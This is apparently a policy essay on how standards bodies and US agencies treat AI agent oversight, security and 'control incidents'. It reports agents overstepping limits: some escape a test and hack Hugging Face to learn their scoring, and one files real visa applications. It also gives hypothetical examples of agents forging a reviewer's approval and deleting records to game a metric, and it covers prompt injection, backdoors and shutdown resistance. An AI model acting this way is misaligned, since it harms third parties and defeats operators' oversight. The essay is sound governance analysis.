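JTC 1, the information technology committee that oversees SC 42 and SC 27, decided in 2017 to create SC 42 as a "system integration entity" for AI. According to the *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024), ISO's technical management board then reviewed the decision and sent comments. SC 42 responded at its first meeting, in Beijing in April 2018, by adding societal concerns to its programme of work. IEC's approval had included these concerns from the start.

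A committee on AI therefore doesn't automatically take responsibility for values. At ISO, they were added to the programme only after a review by a higher body. SC 42's scope still mentions neither ethics nor safety. Under that scope, SC 42 covers the whole area of AI, serves as the focus of JTC 1's work on the subject, and guides other ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications.

In December 2020, ISO listed 6 published SC 42 standards and 22 under development. By September 2024, SC 42 had published 32 standards and had 44 active projects, in working groups on foundations, data, trustworthiness, use cases and computation.

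SC 27, the subcommittee for information security, kept responsibility for security and privacy. Its ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on security threats to AI systems, such as poisoned training data, and its ISO/IEC 27091 covers privacy in AI systems. Both were still drafts in 2025.

SC 42 writes some texts jointly with other committees, including those for software testing, health informatics and functional safety. It has only what its business plan calls an enhanced liaison with SC 27, so each committee controls its own drafts. This is a reasonable way to avoid duplicate work, but each committee could leave a shared problem to the other. For example, an attacker might forge the message in which the household agent's owner approves a purchase, which would involve both security and human oversight.

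The boundary isn't strict in practice. SC 42 has begun one specification on removing identifying details from training data, a privacy subject, and another on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail.

JTC 1 has also begun examining how committees with broad subjects should relate to other committees. At its May 2026 meeting in São Paulo, it set up an ad hoc group on "horizontal function", meaning work that cuts across many areas of standardisation. The group's task is to justify a process for identifying the committees that do such work, similar to one IEC already has (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). Laura Lindsay, who is due to chair JTC 1 from 2027, leads the group.

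SC 42 and SC 27 are both obvious candidates. By April 2024, SC 42 had approved forms to identify some of its documents as horizontal, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). If JTC 1 recognised both committees, a standard for hospital agents might take its oversight concepts from SC 42 and its security controls from SC 27. That would save work and reduce contradictions, but any subject that both committees had overlooked would be missing from many standards at once. The group's task is still several steps away from such an arrangement.

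### Four standards and what an assessor could check

Four of SC 42's texts are especially relevant to agents:

| Standard | Subject | What it sets | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management of AI | Required processes for an organisation | Published December 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Risk management | Recommended process for an organisation | Published February 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Human oversight | Guidance for organisations on controlling and monitoring systems | Final draft by June 2026 |
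| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | Capabilities of a system and the structure of its records | Final draft by June 2026 |

ISO/IEC 42001 specifies a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to pursue its goals and check its progress. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assess and treat risks, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must explain which it applies.

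SC 42 took this approach from SC 27, the security committee. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2026) notes that SC 42 developed 42001 to align with ISO/IEC 27001, SC 27's standard for managing information security. SC 27 could therefore have written most of the framework, but probably not the requirement that an organisation assess how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and societies and consider the results in its risk assessment.

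An auditor can test whether an organisation does these things, but not whether its agent behaves acceptably. Suppose the online shop with the refund agent applies for a certificate. The auditor would look for the policy, the impact assessment and evidence that managers discussed it. The shop could have all of these while its agent wrongly refused refunds to customers writing in a second language six times as often as to other customers, because 42001 sets no limit on error rates. The impact assessment would at least give the shop a reason to check for such a difference.

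Certificates for management systems usually last three years, with yearly checks. The shop might change the model behind its agent several times in that period. This is less of a problem if the shop's process includes retesting after each change, but then the quality of the retesting matters much more than the certificate.

ISO/IEC 23894 has less force because it contains only guidance. It adapts ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. An organisation following the guidance identifies its risks, analyses and evaluates them, decides how to treat them and monitors the results.

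SC 42 has gone further on human oversight than a security committee probably would. Security standards often require a second person to approve a sensitive action, but they seldom deal with how people monitor and control a system over its whole life. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), the draft of 42105, covers this kind of oversight.

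This draft extends ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, which covers whether people can observe a system's state and how control passes between parties. Both are easy to test. If the refund agent has approved a claim but not yet paid it when the reviewer takes over, the reviewer needs to see that payment is outstanding. A tester could interrupt the agent at twenty points and check whether the reviewer gets the right information each time. But 42105 is only guidance, so it cannot require a developer to include a stop button.

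ISO/IEC 24970 comes closest to specifying a testable property of a system. A tester could send the refund agent 100 requests and count how many of its decisions are logged with the required details. It is less clear how much the standard will require. Its original scope, in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2024), covered "common capabilities, requirements and a supporting information model". An information model sets out what each record contains and how records relate to each other.

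In October 2024 SC 42 reworded the document's scope. The document now "describes common capabilities" and provides requirements and guidance on the information model, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). On one reading, a developer who logs an event must record it in a certain way, but the document only describes the ability to log that event and doesn't require it. If so, a tester could check the format of the refund agent's records more easily than their completeness.

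Logging is also the least distinctive of the four subjects, because security specialists have kept logs for decades. An AI log has the additional purpose of helping to explain the agent's decisions. A security log might show that the agent refused a claim at 14:05 using its own login, but someone investigating a wrongful refusal also needs to know what the agent read and which version of the model it used.

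SC 42's concern with values is easier to see in its less prominent work. It has published documents on bias, and by June 2026 it had a nearly finished text on societal concerns and ethical considerations. Its draft on AI-enhanced nudging was then out for ballot, with publication planned for April 2027. That draft might apply to the refund agent that talks customers into accepting a voucher.

Members sometimes disagree about which projects to start. At the October 2024 meeting, Germany and the UK objected to proceeding with a template for documenting ethical issues. Australia, the UK and the US objected to a proposal on assessing reliability, and the UK and the US objected to one on describing machine learning models. The resolutions do not include reasons for the objections. Since the technical proposals drew at least as many objections as the ethical one, the votes are poor evidence that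 members are especially resistant to work on ethics. All three projects were on SC 42's list in 2026.

### Risk to the organisation and risk to people

The EU's AI Act provided an outside check on SC 42's texts. JTC 21, the European committee, could have met much of the Commission's request for standards by adopting international ones, and it did so for some subjects. The logging standard is on its way to becoming both an international and a European standard, and ISO/IEC 42001 became a European standard in 2026.

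For risk management and quality management, JTC 21 wrote its own texts instead. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, had explained that the Act regulates AI systems as products and addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, while the existing international standards mainly addressed risk from the organisation's point of view.

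JTC 21 makes the same distinction in its draft European standard, prEN 18228. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), applies to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations".

A hypothetical company that sells an agent for screening job applicants illustrates the difference. The agent misreads foreign diplomas and wrongly rejects 600 qualified people a year. Fixing this would cost €300,000 a year. The company's lawyers estimate a 2% chance each year of a lawsuit costing €5 million, an expected loss of €100,000 a year. If the company considers only its own losses, it will count the harm to applicants only as a lawsuit risk and leave the fault unfixed.

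Under the European draft, the company would have to estimate the probability and severity of the harm to the applicants. It would then compare the result with the criteria for acceptable risk it had already set. The chance of a lawsuit would not affect the size of that harm.

This criticism applies more clearly to 23894 than to 42001. An organisation that follows 23894 can choose "treat applicants fairly" as an objective, which makes unfair rejections a risk to that objective, but it doesn't have to. 42001 does require the organisation to assess effects on people, though the organisation still decides how much weight to give them.

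JTC 21 took its method largely from product safety, as the draft's introduction states. The draft's process starts from hazards and closely resembles that of ISO 14971, the medical device standard. The provider (the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name) must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, intentional or not, including misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. That would be relevant to a refund agent whose customers send their own agents.

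Like ISO 14971, the draft lets the provider set the acceptable level of risk but requires objective criteria. Such criteria are harder to set for interference with fundamental rights than for injuries, and an annex discusses how to set them.

Even this draft would leave out some harm to people, because it counts damage to property only when the damage can affect health, safety or fundamental rights. The $80 lost by a customer who was refused a refund would probably not qualify by itself, though the sixfold difference between language groups might qualify as possible discrimination. The refund agent is also unlikely to be high-risk under the Act, so its maker would have little legal reason to use the standard.

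### The European drafts on cybersecurity and oversight

JTC 21's main drafts reached public comment or approval in the middle of 2026:

| Text | Subject | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Approval vote closed 11 June 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft sent out for comment and vote, May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Public comment from 15 May to 14 July 2026 |
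| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft published in the UK on 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft published in the UK on 30 July 2026 |

A dedicated AI committee wrote the cybersecurity draft, but the draft follows the usual method of a security body, from listing assets to testing measures. The measures address poisoned training data, poisoned models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in models. For most of these, CEN-CENELEC sets out how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control them. The testing requirements include assumptions about how much the attacker knows.

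The choice of method therefore seems to depend on the subject at least as much as on the institution. JTC 21 used hazard analysis for risks to rights and a threat model for attacks. The institution may have somewhat influenced the purpose of the cybersecurity draft, which presents attacks as a possible cause of harm to safety, health or fundamental rights. A company's own threat model would be more likely to consider only damage to its systems. But the Act requires cybersecurity in order to protect people, so a security committee given the same request might have written something similar.

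The draft covers only AI-specific cybersecurity and leaves conventional security to other standards. Its section on threats to generative models, which most current agents are built on, takes up about one of the roughly twelve pages on measures. An email with hidden instructions for the household agent would presumably belong in that section. The draft doesn't seem to focus mainly on attacks on agents, though length is only a crude guide.

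The human oversight draft is more prescriptive than its international counterpart. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as containing requirements as well as guidance, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service.

JTC 21 planned to cover oversight, logging and transparency together, and its risk management draft from May still refers to a single document on all three. By the summer the logging and oversight texts were separate. The British edition of the oversight draft, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), appeared two months after the one on logging and eleven weeks after the cybersecurity draft opened for comment. JTC 21, a dedicated AI committee, did not finish its oversight draft first even though it had a legal request to write one, but the gap is too short to prove that it gave oversight a lower priority.

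All these texts are late, as the Commission's 2023 request asked for them by April 2025. Under the October 2025 measures, a draft that receives a positive vote at the comment stage can skip the final vote. CEN-CENELEC explained that JTC 21 will then address the comments in the next version of the standard. A trade union that finds a gap in the oversight draft may therefore have to wait until that version for a fix, although the draft can still fail if enough national members vote against it.

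The target for publication is the last quarter of 2026. If comment on the oversight draft lasted two months, as it did for the cybersecurity draft, it would have ended around the end of September, leaving three months to count votes, edit and publish. The presumption of conformity comes later, once the Commission has cited the standard. The same applies to the European edition of 42001, according to its Irish catalogue entry, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2026).

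The Act's main requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, partly because the standards were not ready. For general-purpose models, the Commission had already turned to a code of practice written outside the standards bodies.

### Work on agents

SC 42's 2022 terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals. Three US agencies adopted a similar definition in October 2026.

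It has done little on agents since then, at least under that name. The June 2026 list from ISO shows 49 SC 42 projects under development, and none of the titles mentions agents. The nearest projects are:

- a framework for human-machine teaming, registered but at an early stage (20.00 in ISO's numbering, where 60.60 means published)
- requirements and guidance for organisations that put such teaming into practice, also at 20.00
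- a report on use cases of human-machine teaming, at the committee stage (30.60), which SC 42 had planned to publish by April 2026
- a list of data elements for reporting AI incidents, at 20.00

The teaming projects could become useful for oversight, since an agent and its reviewer are a kind of team. But a standard on teaming may assume that a person works alongside the system, while people use agents mainly so that they can do something else. Incident reports would help people learn from failures like the Replit database deletion.

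A proposal from Singapore shows how the programme follows an earlier generation of products. More than 250 experts attended SC 42's April 2026 meeting (InDiplomacy, 2026), where members discussed the proposed standard for testing generative AI through benchmarks and red teaming. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) presented it as covering generative AI systems in general, but the standard's title on the ISO list refers more narrowly to "prompt-based text-to-text systems". That description fits a chatbot that answers a question about refunds. If an agent also pays the refund, some of its most important behaviour may be out of scope because it goes beyond producing text.

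JTC 1 itself has prioritized subjects other than agents. In November 2025 it decided to publish reports on uncrewed systems, neuromorphic computing and "CitiVerse", its term for virtual versions of cities (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025). The main outcomes of its May 2026 meeting did not include agents either, but they included a survey on future work, open from June to August, in which national bodies could have proposed the subject.

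Meanwhile, the International Telecommunication Union's security group, Study Group 17, had begun work on a "Landscape of Trust Framework for Agentic AI". It informed SC 42, the dedicated AI committee, in December 2025, as recorded in ITU's *LS/o on new work item of TR.ltf-AAI* (2025).

SC 42's slow pace makes it hard for the committee to catch up with new AI models. Work on the oversight guidance began in August 2023, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025), and took about 34 months to reach a final draft. The logging project, registered in March 2024, took about 27 months. The 15 models in the Princeton reliability study came out over roughly the same period as the logging drafts.

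OpenAI launched its Operator agent and shut it down as a separate product between two ISO/IEC ballots on guidance for how people should oversee such systems. The committee ballot opened on 20 December 2024. OpenAI released Operator in January 2025, replaced it with ChatGPT agent in July and shut it down at the end of August. The next ballot opened on 24 November.

SC 42 has also been slow to update its terminology. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but by June 2026 SC 42 had not published the amendment that adds generative AI to its 2022 terminology standard. If SC 42 registered a standard on agents in January 2027 and gave it 36 months, as it did for its work on nudging, the standard would come out in January 2030.

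Because SC 42 works slowly, it is better placed to write general requirements on oversight than detailed ones on agent behaviour. "A person can stop the system and see what it has left unfinished" would have been good advice for Operator and will probably be good advice for its successors. A list of current attacks, or a test based on today's models, could be out of date before the second ballot. Yet SC 42 has so far written its main oversight text as guidance rather than requirements.

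### The security committee's gender action plan

At least one security committee, SC 27, pays attention to values. At a workshop in Nuremberg on 10 March 2026, Anna Gallet, ISO's project manager for diversity and inclusion, described SC 27 as the first and only ISO committee with an established gender action plan. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) reported that the plan follows ISO's own, which aims for more balanced participation in committees and for standards that consider both women's and men's perspectives.

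The keynote speaker, Michelle Parkouda, gave examples of security and privacy problems that can arise when drafters ignore gender, some involving location tracking. Participants were encouraged to start by assuming that differences between women and men may exist, even where none are apparent.

This could change a threat model. Suppose a couple shares the household agent, and one of them is abusive. If an analyst trusts everyone who has the household's password, the abuser can ask the agent where their partner is going on Friday. An analyst who considers who is most often stalked, and by whom, is more likely to list a partner as an attacker. That analyst might then require that each adult have a separate login and get a notice when someone else looks at their calendar. These ordinary access controls would protect a person's autonomy from someone inside the home.

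The plan shows that a security committee can organise work around a value. It is weaker evidence that the standards themselves have changed. The workshop had 90 participants, less than 5% of SC 27's registered experts. JTC 1 reported that participants later drew on the workshop in working group discussions, but it did not name a clause that changed as a result. The plan also covers only one value and does not address whether people can stop or correct an agent. It follows an ISO-wide policy, so some of the credit belongs to ISO and to the people in SC 27 who took the policy up.

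SC 42 had no such plan in March 2026, although its 2024 business plan lists gender equality among the UN goals that 42001 supports. It has instead published documents on identifying and treating bias in AI systems. For a woman whose application is screened by an AI agent, those documents could matter more than the committee's gender balance, if the agent's developer uses them.

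## How did a US inquiry into agent security come to include agents that nobody attacked?

SC 42 had no project on AI agents as of June 2026, but CAISI, the US government's AI centre, had opened an inquiry into them in January. The inquiry was about security, but it also covered models that nobody had attacked or tampered with. In October, CAISI and two security agencies published guidance on control incidents, in which an agent breaks its operator's limits although nobody told it to. CAISI had included such behaviour from the start, before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems between January and October.

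### The third risk in the January request

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) came out on 8 January, and CAISI accepted comments until 9 March. CAISI set aside the flaws that agents share with other software and concentrated on three risks that arise from the machine learning model inside an agent:

- adversarial attacks, such as instructions planted in an email or corrupted training data
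- backdoors that somebody has deliberately placed in a model
- "uncompromised models" whose behaviour may still threaten confidentiality, availability or integrity

CAISI gave misaligned objectives and specification gaming, in which a model achieves its goal as stated but not as intended, as examples of the third risk. Suppose the online shop judges its refund agent by how many requests are still open at the end of the day, and the agent deletes them all to bring the number to zero. Nobody has tampered with the model and no fraudster is involved, but the shop has lost its records. The case belongs in a security inquiry because the loss affects the records' integrity and availability.

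CAISI's wording doesn't require an attacker, but it keeps the traditional test of harm. This probably made the third risk easier for security specialists to accept, much as IETF engineers could call surveillance an attack without taking a position on human rights. The test also limits what the inquiry covers. If the agent brings the number to zero by refusing every difficult claim instead of deleting it, the cause is the same, but all the records are accurate and in place. The refused customers have lost their money, but confidentiality, integrity and availability are intact unless those words are read very broadly. The same is true if the agent favours some customers over others.

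CAISI also limited the inquiry to agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, and it did not want comments on the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. The inquiry therefore covered an agent that breaks into a bank without being told to, but not a criminal's use of an agent to break into one.

The law CAISI cited as its authority covers the safety of AI systems as well as their robustness to attack, so it did not require CAISI to focus so narrowly on security. CAISI's stated reasons for doing so were mostly economic. It worried that security problems would slow the adoption of agents and weaken US competitiveness, though it also mentioned future risks to critical infrastructure and public safety.

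Human oversight came into the inquiry as a security control. CAISI asked about approvals for consequential actions and ways to undo what an agent has done. It also asked how people manage the risks when an agent deals with "humans who are not using the AI agent system directly", such as the people the household agent corresponds with. The nine questions CAISI marked as priorities for respondents with little time included those on approvals and undoing actions, but not the one on people who aren't using the agent.

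In February, while the comment period was still open, NIST made the request part of a wider programme, the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST also invited comments, due in April, on a separate paper about agents' identity and authorisation, and planned listening sessions on barriers to adoption in particular sectors. NIST wanted agents to work securely "on behalf of" their users, and none of the programme's three pillars, on standards, protocols and research, covers agents' effects on anyone else.

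### What the respondents asked for

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), NIST's own account of the replies, reports that respondents widely agreed on three points: agents bring new security threats, these threats are a barrier to adoption, and the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. Respondents wanted the government to explain how to implement good practice, help organisations share information and promote standards.

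In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review from the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, Wallsten and Lam (2026) counted over 80 substantive filings. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks to agents instead of building a new one. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and several trade associations took this view. Extending the frameworks suits companies that already follow them, but it is also reasonable, since a payment cap or a restricted login works on an agent much as it does on other software.

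Respondents focused mostly on attackers. They broadly agreed that the greatest threat was indirect prompt injection, in which material the agent reads contains hidden instructions. Several wanted at least one fixed control outside the model because, in research cited by two think tanks, attacks that adapt to a model's defences had succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Many respondents also wanted human approval to depend on the stakes. Docusign, which sells software for signing contracts, gave the example of an agent that renews a $1 million contract without a checkpoint. ServiceNow, Intuit and Okta made similar recommendations. This is a sensible way to use a reviewer's time, but somebody has to decide whose stakes count. A shop that ranks decisions by payment size will put a refusal to pay a customer $80 at the bottom, even if the customer needed the money for rent.

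Only the last of the review's ten points, on shared infrastructure, explicitly mentions agents that nobody attacked. The Princeton reliability researchers argued there that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%. For the refund agent's 10,000 monthly requests, that would mean between ten mistakes a month and one every ten months.

Wallsten and Lam report that Anthropic and Microsoft both said the standard definitions of an incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. Under those definitions, which come from a federal information security law and NIST's incident response guide, SP 800-61, an event counts as an incident only if it lacks lawful authority or breaks a law or policy.

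Suppose the refund agent is allowed to record refunds and to fill in the box that shows who approved them. One night, to clear a backlog, it enters the reviewer's name on 40 refunds above $200 that the reviewer has never seen. There is no intruder, and the agent uses its own login and permissions. The shop's security staff could argue about whether the agent lacked authority, but the shop's only check on large refunds has clearly failed.

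Some filings came from organisations whose main concern is not security. SC 42's Japanese national body mainly answered the questions on how to assess an agent's security. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, cited research on AI models that resist being shut down. According to the institute's summary, *NIST RFI Response*, its filing also drew on real incidents and on legal and institutional ways to keep humans in control. Both cases suggest that organisations with broader interests will contribute to a security inquiry if that is the one open to them, though they have to phrase their concerns as security problems.

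The review links to about 70 filings, none from a trade union or consumer federation. This is only moderate evidence that such groups did not file, because the list omits at least one filing, from the Future of Life Institute. The review lists ten filings as specifically answering the question on agents' dealings with other people and systems, and 22 as specifically answering the priority question on restricting where an agent can act. Many others answered that whole group of questions without singling any out. CAISI's choice of priorities may explain much of the difference.

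### A workshop, then a break-in

Separately, NIST held a workshop on incident management for more than 400 people on 14 May, in response to a directive in the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report in November. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

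NIST had access to a still broader list of incidents, in slides on its website by In-Q-Tel (2026), a venture investor that serves US intelligence agencies. The slides divide AI incidents into intentional and unintentional ones, and the unintentional ones include unauthorised decisions, user error and discrimination.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the break-in, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

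The July incident closely fits the third risk in CAISI's January request. Nobody had hijacked the agents or directed them to attack Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying to better understand their score in ways the test's designers did not intend, and they compromised another company's systems along the way.

Similar reports followed about models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. Estimates of how often this happened vary enormously. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reported that many of the companies' researchers thought there might have been hundreds or thousands of escapes over the summer. *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* (Dempsey) cited an account of tens of thousands of incidents. Poor monitoring may explain some of the gap, but people who count incidents also need to agree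 on what an incident is.

### The definition of a control incident

CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, published its guidance with the NSA and CISA on 16 October. Under the guidance, a control incident occurs when "one or more" agents break explicit or implicit limits that the operator set, either on their task or to ensure human oversight. The incident can occur in development, testing or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the organisation.

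The 40 refunds approved in the reviewer's name are a clear case because the shop requires a person's approval to ensure oversight, and the agent bypassed that requirement without being told to. Nobody has to decide whether the agent had lawful authority or whether any of the refunds was wrong.

The word "implicit" matters because no operator can list everything an agent must not do. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) discusses a model that Anthropic asked to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. Hoefer considers this very similar to a control incident. Even if Anthropic never explicitly ruled out using the live site, that limit was implicit in the instruction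 to practise.

Only uninstructed actions count, so the agencies exclude anything an adversary directed through planted text. They also exclude actions that result from a backdoor deliberately placed in the model. Such an action may be a serious cybersecurity incident, but the agencies do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident.

These exclusions correspond to the first two risks in the January request, which leaves the third. There is a practical reason to separate the third from the others. If a planted email caused the household agent to forward bank statements, the developer needs to find the email, block others like it and perhaps call the police. If the agent forwarded them without being told to, there is no attacker to find, and it could do so again even if every message in the inbox were harmless.

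The cause can be hard to establish, though. An agent might read a thousand web pages before it does something strange, and an investigator has to rule out a planted instruction on any of them. Causes can also be mixed. Suppose an adversary plants an email asking for one bank statement, but the agent then logs in to the bank and sends five years of them. The agencies exclude an incident only when an adversary's instructions are its "primary cause", so what the agent did beyond the request could still count as a control incident.

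Messages between agents raise a further problem. If one agent proposes an attack and 700 others join, most of them are acting on a suggestion from an agent that is neither their operator nor obviously an adversary. The phrase "one or more" agents suggests the agencies would treat the whole group as the source, which seems the more useful reading.

### Why the two kinds of incident only partly overlap

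NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish control incidents, whose source is an AI system, from cybersecurity incidents, whose target is information or a system. The Hugging Face break-in appears to have been both. The agencies call the two kinds "not coextensive" because an agent can also break its limits outside the cyber domain. Their examples include making unauthorised payments, moving physical machinery and contacting outsiders without permission.

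The October definition therefore differs from the third risk in the January request, although both concern agents that nobody attacked. In January, CAISI looked for a threat to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The agencies now look for a broken limit. A case can pass one of these tests and fail the other, as the earlier examples and an invented warehouse robot illustrate:

| Case | Third risk in January? | Control incident? |
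|---|---|---|
| Agent forwards bank statements because of a planted email | No, it is an attack | No, an adversary instructed it |
| Agent pays with a card number from an old message | Arguably | Yes |
| Warehouse agent moves a robot arm outside its permitted area | Probably not | Yes |
| Agent told to tidy the inbox deletes the landlord's notice | Yes, the notice is lost | Probably not, if deleting was allowed |
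| Refund agent wrongly refuses 100 customers | Only on a generous reading | Probably not |
| Refund agent pushes vouchers on the shop's orders | No | No, the operator instructed it |

The new test covers the robot arm, which could injure somebody. It does not cover the customers who are refused refunds or those who accept vouchers, because deciding claims is the refund agent's job and a wrong decision does not break a limit on the agent.

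Defining incidents by the operator's limits also means that a less careful operator may report fewer of them. Suppose two shops use the same agent, and one requires approval for refunds above $200 while the other lets it refund any amount. If the agent refunds $500 without approval, that is a control incident at the first shop but perhaps not at the second. Counting implicit limits reduces this problem but may not remove it, so comparisons of companies by their number of control incidents should account for how tightly each company restricts its agents.

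The agencies also define a near-miss, which is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the household agent tried the other card while the shop's checkout happened to be down, that would probably qualify. Hoefer argues that near-miss reports can reveal which controls repeatedly come close to failing, whereas an accident shows what failed once. Such reports would have helped with the Therac-25, whose operators saw frequent malfunctions long before anyone understood the overdoses.

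The NSA's own announcement describes the new term as covering significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent (NSA, 2026). The joint definition requires no such impact and refers to the operator's limits, not the user's intent. The difference could matter when the user and the operator are different people. A customer who uses the refund agent doesn't intend it to refuse a valid claim, so a refusal could fit the announcement's wording. But the announcement is not the definition, and the NSA probably did not mean to cover refunds. The announcement's three examples are unsanctioned network activity, data theft and the compromise of systems, which are all familiar to security specialists, and none involves a payment or a physical movement.

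### What led to the guidance

The agencies arrange their ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Hale (2026) noted in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that they follow existing NIST advice such as its Cybersecurity Framework. Most respondents to the January request had asked for this.

The guidance also describes an agent in almost the same words as the January request, with "SI" in place of "AI". To explain how a control incident differs from a cybersecurity incident, the agencies quote the definition that Anthropic and Microsoft had criticised in March, which appears in SP 800-61 and the federal security law. The new term fills the gap the two companies described, so they may have influenced it. But CAISSI's staff could have noticed the gap themselves, since their January request already combined uncompromised models with the standard security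 properties.

There is also circumstantial evidence that the summer's escapes had an effect. The January request covered agents in development and deployment, while the October guidance is mainly for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. OpenAI and the other companies had lost control of their agents in training and testing environments. Johnson presented the guidance as coming after those escapes, and wrote that cybersecurity experts had found that the companies' testing environments lacked some of the recommended protections.

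However, neither the guidance's introduction and definitions nor the NSA announcement mentions the January request or Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and other unintended actions in early October, in the same fortnight that the guidance appeared. A White House task force then told developers that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to Hoefer, the task force put a senior defence official in charge of designing a reporting process the day before the agencies published their practices.

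In January, CAISI's own wording for the inquiry already included agents that nobody attacked, so the July break-in cannot explain their inclusion. The break-in may well explain why the guidance focuses on testing and why it appeared in October, but the agencies have not confirmed this.

### People affected by a control incident

The definition of a control incident is about the operator's control over its agent. The practices address effects on people mainly at the reporting stage, which involves coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. NIST, NSA and CISA also advise organisations to set up a channel for receiving information from affected third parties. A hospital that noticed somebody else's agent in its records could use such a channel.

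Neither the definitions nor the headings of the ten practices mention fairness, discrimination or rights. The agencies suggest that an incident's severity may depend on the agent's actions and on the impact on "internal or external systems". They present these as examples and leave severity scores for future work, so effects on people could still be added. But if an agent sends a false accusation to somebody's employer, that person could lose their job even though the only effect on systems is one extra email.

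Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argued in December that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Recent incidents give some support to this complaint, because the people affected have often learned about them late:

- OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox.
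- Google's Gemini hacked three companies during another laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when a newspaper asked.
- An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the police in early October.

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes the first two cases, and Hoefer describes the third. The Philadelphia case shows why a duty to notify would not be enough. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a notification deadline that ran from discovery would have made little difference.

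Since the ten practices are voluntary, a developer can ignore the reporting stage. No US federal law clearly requires companies to report such escapes. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, using essentially the same definition of an incident.

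The EU's AI Act has the opposite weakness to the US guidance. According to Fischer and Presta, its definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The definition therefore includes discrimination, but arguably not the Hugging Face break-in, which may have caused none of these harms. The European Commission has said in non-binding guidance that cybersecurity breaches count. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

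A reporting rule could include both definitions, since each covers incidents that the other misses. A screening agent that rejects applicants because of their nationality could cause a serious incident under the European law without breaking its operator's limits. An agent that escapes from a test and harms nobody has caused a control incident. Its developer may learn a great deal from it, but nobody would have a reason to report it under a definition based on harm to people.

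Courts, buyers and insurers can all give voluntary guidance more force later. Wallsten and Lam expect a published NIST standard to become a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases. They wrote about agent security standards before the October guidance came out, but their argument applies to it too. An insurer that covers "control incidents" would pay for the 40 falsely approved refunds but perhaps not for the 100 wrongful refusals.

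In November, NIST (2026) also continued its work on attackers by publishing a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning systems and ways to mitigate them, with a focus on agents. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. Comments are open until 18 December. According to its workshop announcement, NIST's future work on incidents also includes updating SP 800-61. That update would be the natural place to decide whether to include control incidents in NIST's general advice to organisations, including the shops and suppliers to households that run agents without training them.

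## Do security bodies' texts on agents leave out oversight and values?

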